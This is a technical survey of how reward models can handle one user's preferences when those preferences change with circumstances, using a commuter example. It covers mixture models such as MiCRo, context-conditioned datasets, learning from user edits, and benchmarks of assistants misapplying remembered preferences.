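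Larger menus also help, as the last column of the table shows. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, models a person whose choices come from two systems of thought. It recovers the person's underlying preference from how the relative popularity of two options changes when a third is added, and menus of two and three options are enough to estimate the whole model.

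### Learning two goals from one person's rankings

A ranking links several comparisons even without session records, and Myers and colleagues state a condition under which rankings are enough. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, a mixture of M components is generically identifiable from rankings of K items when

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is the factorial. "Generically" allows exceptions for special combinations of parameters. The condition covers only one component when each ranking has four or five items, up to two with six or seven items, and up to six with eight or nine. It comes from earlier work in which every ranking covers all the items, and Myers and colleagues extend it to the more practical case where each ranking covers K items from a larger set.

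The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhao and colleagues prove that two components are identifiable with only four items if the items have known, non-redundant features and some people rank them all. They describe the question as open for three or more components, since they want a guarantee without exceptions. Neither result covers the commuter, who has only three answers to rank.

Myers and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to within-person mixing than almost anything else in this literature. They asked 24 people to rank sets of six recorded flights of a simulated lunar lander. For each set, a participant was randomly told either to land softly on the pad (60% of the time) or to stay in the air as long as possible (40%). The learning algorithm didn't receive the instruction, so it had to separate rankings that one person had made with two different goals.

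Given 15 rankings from each person, the two-component mixture predicted that person's later rankings with an average log-likelihood of −5.91. Guessing uniformly among the 720 possible orders would score −6.58, so the mixture made the observed ranking about twice as probable as uniform guessing would. A baseline with one reward function scored −8.23, worse than guessing.

However, the baseline crudely added up the features of each top-ranked flight and scaled the total to a fixed length, so badly scaled predictions could explain part of its poor score. Stronger evidence comes from simulations in which Myers and colleagues fitted one-component and two-component versions of the same ranking model. As the number of rankings grew, the two-component version's error fell, while the one-component version's error stayed roughly constant.

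Fifteen rankings is already a small number, but an algorithm that chose the questions needed only nine or ten to match the final accuracy of random questions. Before each question, it searched for the set of flights whose ranking would reveal the most about the unknown components. A chatbot developer could choose sets of answers the same way, although few users would rank six long answers even once. The experiment also assigned the goals, whereas a commuter's needs arise from circumstances that may be less distinct.

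### MiCRo and its error bound

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, apply mixtures to language-model rewards and let the weights depend on the prompt. Their model of a choice is

P(a over b | x) = Σ_k f_k(x) σ(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b)),

where a small network called the router produces the weights f_k(x). The components are linear layers, or heads, on top of an existing reward model with three billion parameters, which stays frozen. Instead of alternating EM steps, training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability directly. The effect is similar, because the gradient gives each head the same weight that EM's first step would. An extra penalty keeps any single head from dominating by pushing the weights for each prompt towards equality.

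Shen and colleagues justify the design with a lower bound on the loss of any single reward function r:

L(r) ≥ 2ρK · E_x[Var_k(p̄_k(x))] + H.

K is the number of components, and ρ is the smallest share any component has for any prompt. p̄_k(x) is component k's average chance of preferring the first of two responses, over pairs the language model generates. Var_k is the variance across components, and H is the randomness left in each choice once the component is known. The more the components disagree, the greater the loss any single reward function must incur.

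The bound is weaker than it looks because Shen and colleagues assume that the same language model generates both responses independently. Neither position then has an advantage, so p̄_k(x) is one half for every component and the variance is zero. The argument still works if one computes the variance for each pair of responses before averaging over pairs. For the commuter, this version gives a bound of 0.64, compared with a loss of 0.69 for the best pooled model and 0.38 for a model given the situation.

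The proof does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, so it applies to any prediction made without knowing which component is active, including one from a perfectly correct mixture. The commuter's pooled scores already match every win rate, so a mixture would have the same loss of 0.69 on isolated choices. The avoidable part of the loss comes from not knowing the situation, so learning several reward functions reduces it only if something at the time of the choice indicates which one to use.

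The second stage of MiCRo supplies that indication. Each example now includes some context c, such as a written description of what the user wants, and the router learns to choose heads from it. The training target for the weight on head k is

ω_k ∝ f_k(x, c) · p_k^(1/τ),

where p_k is the probability that head k gave to the person's actual choice and τ is a constant called the temperature. This is the Hedge algorithm, which shifts weight towards whichever experts have recently predicted best. At τ = 1 it is identical to EM's first step. Shen and colleagues use τ = 0.001 or less, which comes close to picking a single winner. If one head gave the choice a probability of 0.80 and another gave it 0.79, equal starting weights would become odds of about 290,000 to 1.

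### What the MiCRo experiments measured

The main training data come from two datasets that rate responses on several criteria. HelpSteer2 has five, including correctness and verbosity, and the part of RPR used here has nine, including clarity, humour and scientific rigour. For each criterion, Shen and colleagues turned the ratings into pairwise choices. They dropped the pairs on which all criteria agreed, pooled the rest and removed the criterion labels. This left 23,500 training choices from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. They later gave the router 50 examples per criterion, with a description of the criterion attached.

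| Model | Accuracy on RPR | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward function | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| Mixture with the same weights for every prompt | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| MiCRo with its router | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| ARMO, a larger model trained on detailed ratings | 84.0% | 71.1% |
| MiCRo with the best head for each criterion | 92.1% | 81.1% |

The last row shows that some heads learned individual criteria well without labels. But the head for each criterion was chosen by its score on the test data, so the row measures what the heads learned rather than the accuracy a user would get. The router often fails to find the right head. On creativity, for example, the best head is right 90% of the time, the routed model 63% and the single reward function 68%. Tripling the number of router examples raised the routed model's accuracy only to 67%.

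The 16-point gain on RPR also depends on the conflict the researchers built into the training data. When they instead trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary preference data, the single reward function scored 80.0% on the same RPR test and MiCRo scored 81.1%.

The hidden variable in these experiments is the purpose of the judgement. Like one person's situation, it can change from one record to the next, so a rater ID wouldn't reveal it. Within the same pair, one response can win on clarity and the other on creativity, just as the commuter's preference reverses between the train and the desk.

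However, the dataset designers chose the criteria, and every choice applies exactly one of them. A person on a train may care about brevity, accuracy and tone at once, and weigh them differently than at a desk. Discarding unanimous pairs also made the conflicts sharper than in an ordinary log. The second-stage context also states the criterion outright. For verbosity, it asks for "an expansive, detailed response", and a commuter who typed that would leave no hidden situation to infer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real intent is often implicit and leave this case to future work.

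### What the components learn

Later results cast doubt on whether the heads separate on less artificial data. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained MiCRo and two other mixture-of-experts reward models, in which a router combines several heads, or experts. The training data were choices between online replies on academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics. They measured how evenly the router spread its weights, on a scale where 1 means equal weights for every expert. MiCRo scored 1.00, and an ordinary mixture without MiCRo's penalty scored 0.996. On its own topic, each expert did barely better or slightly worse than the average expert.

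Giving the experts equal weights defeats the purpose of the mixture, because it reduces the mixture to a single reward function. Wang and colleagues score an answer by the weighted average of the experts' scores. Each expert is a weighted sum of the same features, so an average with fixed weights is also a weighted sum of those features.

The remedy reverses MiCRo's penalty. It rewards the router for using few experts for each prompt and encourages similar use of all experts only across a whole batch. It also penalizes correlation between the experts' predictions. Of the examples that each expert handled most strongly, 85% came from a single topic, and experts beat the average on their own topics by 5.6 percentage points. But overall accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 72.6% for MiCRo and 70.7% for a single reward function.

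The more distinct experts were easier to recombine. In a separate test on seven RPR criteria, Wang and colleagues froze the experts and adjusted only the router with 50 examples. Accuracy rose 25.8 points to 72.1%, while MiCRo's rose 9.4 points to 53.3%. A lower score on pooled data can therefore be worth accepting if the developer expects to learn the situation later.

On ordinary preference data, Wang and colleagues label these experts with tasks such as solving competitive mathematics problems, summarising a text and answering multiple-choice questions. These tasks can all be identified from the prompt, which is the router's only input. But the commuter asks the same question in both places, so the router would assign the same weights each time, however distinct the experts were.

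A mixture-of-experts design can also leave the averaging in place. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies robot behaviour, is unusual in naming inconsistency within one annotator as a motivation. Its illustration shows one person judging the same pair of robot movements differently at two times. The model has four experts, and a router chooses their weights based on the movement. It averages the experts' scores before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so each movement still gets one score and the model makes the same prediction at both times. PrefMoE had the highest average result in each of its three benchmark domains, though not on every task. The model cannot represent a person who wants different things on different occasions, so the improvement may come from its extra flexibility.

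MiCRo's formula averages probabilities instead, so it can represent a person who strongly prefers the short answer half the time and the long one the other half. It is better for discovering situations, although both formulas can still predict 50% for a single pair.

### How many components to use

EM needs the number of components in advance. A developer can fit models with different numbers of components and compare how well they predict sessions left out of training. For the commuter, on average, a two-component model makes a three-choice session about 1.4 times as probable as the pooled model does. If the choices were unlinked, a second component couldn't improve the fit, so this test would favour a single component.

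Having too many components seems less harmful than having too few. In one of Myers and colleagues' simulations, the data came from five reward functions. Models with three, five or seven components performed similarly, and only the model with one component was significantly worse. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable when they added more heads than needed, but the router then required more labelled examples. They suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

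Some components may end up with no data. A component with an early lead can receive most of the choices, improve faster than the others, and then receive the rest. Yuan and colleagues discourage this with a penalty that pulls each expert's average weight towards an equal share. Such a penalty is risky when some situations are more common than others. If someone runs commands on real data one time in ten, the penalty would push a two-component model to fill the rare situation's component with choices from the common one.

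Rare situations also have little data. Even if every choice is assigned correctly, the estimates for a component that covers a tenth of the choices are roughly three times as uncertain as those from a model fitted to all of them. A large dataset from many users would help if their situations were similar, for instance if most people wanted short answers while travelling. Everyone could then share the same components, while each person had their own weights and each session was assigned to one component. None of the mixture models described here has this full structure.

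Even a well-supported component may not correspond to a situation. As with the tests for mixing, a careless habit or a lasting change in taste could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues tested their experts' descriptions by having a language model judge which prompts matched each one. The correlation between those judgements and the router's weights averaged 0.38, so even the clearest experts only partly matched their descriptions. To check whether one person's components correspond to situations, the developer could show that person a few sessions from each and ask what they had in common.

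### When nobody knows which component applies

Suppose EM has recovered the commuter's two reward functions perfectly, but a new question gives no clue about where the commuter is. The assistant can do no better than weight the two functions equally. The medium answer again has the highest average score, so separating the situations hasn't changed which answer the assistant gives.

A mixture model can change which answer ranks first when preferences differ in strength. For the person who sometimes runs a database command on real data, a mixture that found the dangerous situation could multiply the large benefit of a backup reminder by that situation's 10% share and rank answers with the reminder first. The developer should still treat the size of that benefit as approximate, because a very strong preference and an even stronger one lead to nearly the same choices.

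Averaging across components also requires their scores to be on the same scale. If the commuter taps carelessly on the train, the train component learns scores of about 1.5, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 0. The medium and long answers then tie for the highest average, even though the commuter's needs haven't changed.

The components are more useful when there is some evidence about the present situation. In one version of their experiment, Shen and colleagues reweighted the heads using 16 labelled choices for each criterion instead of a written description. Accuracy on RPR was 89.7%, compared with 82.2% for the router. Most people would make fewer than 16 choices on one train journey, but a single choice is usually enough to identify the right component when the components are as distinct as the commuter's.

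## Reward models that are given or infer the situation

A mixture model has to infer the commuter's situation from the commuter's choices. A more direct remedy is to give the model the situation as an input. If every recorded choice were labeled with the situation, such as "on the train", an ordinary reward model could learn to score short answers higher on the train and long ones higher at the desk. But the model also needs a label whenever it scores a new answer. The user can supply it, the prompt may hint at it, or software can infer it from the user's history.

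### Stating the context

Pitis and colleagues split the task into choosing a context and then judging the outputs within it. Let Δ_c be the true utility gap between two outputs in context c, and let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate of that gap. If the true context is c and the model assumes ĉ, its error satisfies

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it had the right context. The second is the difference between its estimates for the right context and the assumed one. Suppose a model has learned the commuter's utilities perfectly and compares the short answer with the long one when the commuter is on the train. The first term is zero. If the model wrongly assumes the commuter is at the desk, it estimates a gap of −3 instead of 3, so the second term is 6. If the gap between two answers is the same everywhere, as with a correct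 sum and a wrong one, assuming the wrong place adds no error.

A model can also weight each possible situation by its probability. If it gives the train a probability of 80%, it estimates a gap of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, which is 1.2 too low but still favours the right answer. Pitis and colleagues average utilities over contexts in this way, which avoids the Borda ranking that a pooled fit produces.

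The inequality is simple algebra and doesn't show that either error is small in practice. It does help show how a more detailed context shifts the difficulty from judging the outputs to inferring the context. In the extreme case, the context could name the better response, and all the difficulty would be in inferring the context.

To train and test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues built RPR, the dataset of reversed preferences that the MiCRo experiments later used. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 judgements in pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses and two contexts that call for opposite choices, so a model that ignores the context can be right only half the time. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about vitamins and history suits a student in a nutrition class, and the one about the pizza industry suits a student in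 a business competition.

RPR states the context either as a criterion, such as a formal tone, or as a scenario that led to the request. The table shows how often three models picked the right response.

| Model | Criterion stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| The Mistral model after training on RPR | 98.5% | 96.2% |

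A criterion states the preference directly, as when the commuter asks for a short answer. The first two models often failed to infer the preference when given only a scenario, such as the commuter mentioning the train. Training nearly closed the gap, although the test and training items came from the same generator. On a separate dataset with context in the system prompts, training raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

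Models can also ignore a context that is stated outright. Pitis and colleagues took Chatbot Arena comparisons and added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would reverse its usual preferences and agree with about 22% of the original votes. The Mistral model agreed with 64.8% before training on RPR and 51.8% after. The best large model tested agreed with 35.2%.

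Guessing the context of real conversations helped much less. Without any added context, the trained model predicted 77.2% of the Arena votes. When GPT-4 wrote a plausible context from the prompt and the two responses, accuracy rose to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but this figure is inflated because a context written to explain a choice can reveal it. The small gain when GPT-4 didn't see the choice suggests that the prompt and responses contained little information about the context that the reward model wasn't already using.

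### Learning preferences from edits

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts, and their edits show what they wanted without their having to rate the drafts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov et al., 2024) introduced CIPHER, a system that learns from these edits. CIPHER is now old and was built on GPT-4, but its test is one of the few designed around a single user whose preferences change with the context.

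For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar past documents and retrieves the preferences it inferred for them. A language model merges these into one description and uses it to write a draft, which the user edits. If the edits are substantial, the language model writes a new description that would explain them, and CIPHER stores this description with a numerical representation of the document. If the user changes little, CIPHER stores the description it just used. CIPHER doesn't retrain the language model, and the user can read and correct the stored descriptions.

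Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate a user who wanted bullet points for encyclopedia pages, playful storytelling for news articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER received each document without a source label. The table gives the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
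|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The results for a single preference drawn from all of the user's edits are more important for within-person mixing. On summaries, that preference made the assistant worse than one that had learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a firm but wrong preference pushes the drafts further from what the user wants. On emails, the single preference helped a little, perhaps because the user's wishes for different emails had more in common. The experiment concerns prompts rather than reward models, and the user was simulated, but it is a rare direct comparison of pooled and context-specific learning for one user.

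CIPHER's descriptions were often inaccurate. They were closest to the right one of the user's four or five preferences between 36% and 57% of the time. The version that needed the least editing on emails had the lowest accuracy, 36%. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *PREDICT* that accuracy and the amount of editing are only weakly correlated.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' own method, PREDICT, splits each preference into components, revises them until the assistant's text resembles the user's, and checks each component against several of the user's past texts. On a scale where 0 means no preferences and 100 means the true ones, it scored 41 points higher than CIPHER. It also used about six times as many tokens as a simpler version of itself. But in these tests, they treated each type of document as a different, known user so that they could study inference separately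 from recognising the context. The result therefore shows that PREDICT describes a preference better than CIPHER once the context is clear, but it doesn't test recognising the context, which is the hardest step for the commuter.

PREDICT's checking step could discard the commuter's real preferences. It rates how well each past text supports a component, from −2 to +2, and drops any component with an average below 0.25. "Likes short answers" would score +2 on texts written for the train and −2 on texts written for the desk. With equal numbers of each, the average would be zero, and the step would drop the component. It would keep the component only if the method retrieved mostly texts written for the train.

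Later work improved on CIPHER but did not settle how to recognise the context. The successor to *PREDICT*, described in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), beat CIPHER by 33%. When its prompt also included examples of the user's writing, people preferred its text to CIPHER's 91.8% of the time. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways to train on edits, finds that none is always best, and gets its best results in two domains from a simple combination of them.

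Like *EXACT*, CIPHER can't distinguish identical requests made in different places. If the commuter's two places are equally common, the five most similar past requests all come from the commuter's current place only about 3% of the time, so CIPHER would usually merge conflicting descriptions. Gao and colleagues define context broadly enough to include the current time and the user's calendar, either of which could distinguish the train from the desk, but their experiments used only the documents as context.

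### Writing a rubric for each scenario

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the scenario into explicit scoring criteria. Its example is a user who wants brief replies while driving and more expressive ones in casual settings. The reward model reads the new request, a random sample of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. It then writes a description of the user for this scenario, derives a weighted list of criteria from it, and scores each response against the list.

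The model learns this in three stages. It first imitates filtered examples that OpenAI's o3 model wrote. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point when the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, plus up to half a point when a language-model judge finds that its criteria cover the user's stated preferences. The last stage uses harder examples and rewards only the correct verdict. When scoring, the system can write several rubrics for the same request and average their scores, and it can add scores based on the preferences of similar users.

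The table shows accuracy with a model of eight billion parameters, and standard errors.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% ± 2.1 | 63.3% ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% ± 1.9 | 65.3% ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM with 16 rubrics and 8 similar users | 75.9% ± 1.7 | 68.1% ± 0.7 |

The pooled model, which has no information about the user, scored two points below the basic version on PRISM. It beat several personalised models, including the user-vector method VPL, which scored 58.3%. *P-GenRM* reports that scenario-specific descriptions work better than a fixed description of each user. With o3 as the judge on PRISM, accuracy was 63.9% with scenario-specific descriptions and 58.5% with fixed ones. With a smaller model, the figures were 58.0% and 56.3%. But the two prompting methods differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the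 scenario.

Whether the commuter is driving isn't an input, so a rubric can reflect it only if the request indicates it. For the commuter's question, some rubrics would reward brevity and others detail. Averaging 16 of them would again favor the medium-length answer whenever the two kinds were about equally common.

### Separating the person from the episode

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mixing more directly. It argues that personalised reward models confuse lasting traits with features of a particular episode (a conversation and its current request). Its method converts each past choice into a vector meant to capture the stable preference behind it. It then replaces groups of these vectors with the nearest entries in a codebook that all users share (256 entries for PRISM and 64 for Chatbot Arena). The limited codebook should discard details that belong to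 one episode. The model then combines the user's entries with the current episode to predict a preference.

One version describes the predicted preference in words, and a separate language model uses that description to predict the user's choice. The table compares this version with simpler text-based methods and gives 95% confidence intervals. The test users and conversations didn't appear in training.

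| Information given to the judge | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.3% ± 1.3 | 64.4% ± 3.9 |
| Text description of the stable persona | 57.5% ± 1.2 | 64.1% ± 4.1 |
| Persona plus episode prediction, by Qwen3-235B | 57.1% ± 1.2 | 61.0% ± 4.1 |
| Persona plus episode prediction, by Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% ± 1.4 | 62.5% ± 4.1 |
| EpiPersona | 59.4% ± 1.3 | 66.1% ± 4.0 |

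EpiPersona scores three points higher than the uninformed judge on PRISM, and the intervals don't overlap. The Arena test has only 284 comparisons, and its intervals are too wide to establish an improvement.

The middle rows fit the theory poorly. When a prediction about the current episode is added to the stable persona, all four accuracy figures across the two datasets are slightly lower than for the persona alone, although the paper's discussion describes "minor improvements". The differences are within the margin of error, and different language models wrote the descriptions, so this isn't good evidence that episode information does harm. It does suggest that asking a language model to guess what a person wants in the current episode is not enough to raise accuracy.

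A second version outputs scores, as a standard reward model does. With a three-billion-parameter base, it correctly predicted 60.2% ± 1.8 of choices on PRISM and 59.6% ± 5.7 on Arena, compared with 56.6% ± 1.5 and 51.9% ± 5.3 for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. With an eight-billion-parameter base, its lead was smaller on both datasets. It predicted 58.5% ± 1.8 of choices on PRISM, compared with 57.1% ± 1.6 for the pooled model, and 57.5% ± 5.1 on Arena, compared with 54.1% ± 5.4.

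Zhang and colleagues also compared episodes that resembled the user's history with episodes that didn't. EpiPersona's accuracy was 0.043 lower on the unfamiliar episodes, while the accuracy of two methods that summarise the user in text fell by 0.178 and 0.144. This is the best evidence that EpiPersona generalises across episodes, but a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. EpiPersona led the best alternative by about 5% on unfamiliar episodes. If that alternative was one of the same two methods, it must have beaten EpiPersona on familiar episodes by at least a similar margin.

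The comparison varies the conversation's topic, which is in the model's input, but doesn't hold the request fixed while the person's circumstances change. The experiments also don't check that the codebook entries contain only lasting traits. An entry for "prefers concise answers" could come from a person who always wants them or from one who mostly votes while on the train.

### Whether assistants set a preference aside

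A system that has identified both the preference and the situation must still decide whether the preference applies. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this decision in assistants with a memory of the user. They measure what assistants choose or write, not how reward models score answers, but a reward model with the same information would face the same decision.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the profiles of invented users who like things such as jokes, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages, for example to a tax officer or a loan officer. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each message. The models applied unsuitable preferences in 38% to 86% of cases. The lowest figure came from a small model that also applied only half of the suitable ones. Every model could list all the user's preferences on request, so poor recall doesn't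 explain the errors.

An added instruction to use only suitable preferences made a large difference to some models.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
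| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Much of the failure therefore came from the models' default tendency to follow stored preferences, which they could partly override. Yoon and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for following preferences and rarely for not applying them, but they didn't test this explanation.

*PairPref* tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on less obvious cases. It uses 1,227 pairs of test cases, and only the situation differs within each pair. When models chose among four replies, they chose suitably in both situations in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for random choice. When they wrote their own replies, both were suitable in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. The usual error was to follow the preference in both situations, which happened in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs.

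One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In one situation, the user's wristband only has enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when given it as an option, but when writing freely, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later. Stricter instructions helped less than in *BenchPreS*. With them, GPT-6 Astra followed the preference both times in 54.0% of pairs, down from 71.0%, and its success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%.

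The scores exclude replies that offered one option for each situation. This is reasonable here because the models had the facts they needed to choose one. When an assistant doesn't know the situation, the best reply may be one that covers each possibility, such as the long answer that opens with a summary for the train.

The first test is more relevant because choosing among replies is closer to a reward model's job than writing one. Even on that test, the best model failed on a third of the pairs. Topic alone doesn't show whether a preference applies. A classifier given the preference and the request but not the situation marked the preference for use on both sides of 99.4% of pairs. A reward model needs training examples in which following a known preference is the wrong choice. RPR's reversals are similar, and the large gains from training on them suggest that reward models can learn when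 to follow a preference, at least on synthetic data.

### Asking, reading and inferring

The three ways to obtain the situation have different costs and go wrong differently.

| Source | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | An interruption | The answer goes out of date when the situation changes |
| Reading the prompt | Very little | The prompt contains no clue, or the model ignores it |
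| Inferring from history | Stored data and extra computation | The system applies a preference from the wrong situation |

Asking the commuter where they are helps most when other evidence is weak. If nothing indicates where the commuter is, knowing the situation adds 1 point of average utility, so a question is worthwhile if the annoyance it causes lowers utility by less than 1 point. That limit falls to 0.6 if the prompt makes it 80% likely that the commuter is on the train, and to 0.15 if the commuter has just chosen a short answer over a long one.

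Sometimes a safe answer makes it unnecessary to ask about the situation. For the person who runs a database command on real data one time in ten, an assistant could ask each time whether the data are real. If it always knew, it would average 5 points per command, compared with 4.1 if it always included the backup reminder, so asking gains at most 0.9 points. An unneeded reminder loses 1 point. If the question is just as annoying, the assistant should include the reminder without asking.

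A developer could also collect labels for training by adding a one-tap question about the situation next to some of the votes. Some of these labels could be wrong without changing which answer ranks first. In the mixed logs, the short answer ranks first once about 65% of the votes come from the train, so it would still rank first for "train" if a third of the votes with that label came from the desk. Fewer errors would be enough to make the preference look weaker. With one label in ten wrong, the short answer would beat the long one 86% of the time instead of 95%.

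But the developer has to know what to ask. Place matters to the commuter, but the audience or the purpose may matter more to someone else. Asking "short or long?" avoids this problem for a single reply, but the answer doesn't reveal what tone or formality the user wants in the same situation. Some methods also require more effort than people will give. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' tests, the simulated user wrote every text independently instead of editing a draft. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that requiring people to write summaries from scratch would probably make a product worse to use. Yoon and colleagues also note that checking with the user doesn't suit automated agents that are supposed to work alone.

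Inference from history avoids these interruptions but is still unreliable. *CUPID* tests whether models can infer one user's context-dependent preferences from past sessions. For all ten models, fewer than half of the inferred preferences were right (precision below 50%), and more than a third of the real ones were missed (recall below 65%). Summaries of past sessions helped smaller models but did little for larger ones, and sometimes made them worse. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A wrong inference can also last longer than a wrong answer to a question, because the system may store it and reuse it in every similar case.

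Using a person's history also raises privacy problems. Zhang and colleagues warn that a learned persona could encode someone's political beliefs, health or finances even if the person never stated them. They suggest keeping personal parameters on the user's device or adding noise to protect them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that developers should infer preferences only with explicit consent. Recording situations as well makes the history more revealing, since a record of when the commuter wants short answers also shows when the commuter travels. Reading the clock or calendar alongside the prompt carries a similar privacy risk, while asking the person about their situation reveals only what they choose to answer.

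A system can combine these methods by using history to suggest a preference and letting the user decide. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) describes a video-editing tool that learns preferences from a user's selections, edits and reversals, and retrieves only those from contexts compatible with the new task. The user can confirm or dismiss each preference before it affects the result. A chatbot could similarly ask, "Short answers, as on your last commute?" The commuter would need to confirm this only once per journey, as long as the chatbot stopped relying on the answer when the journey ended.
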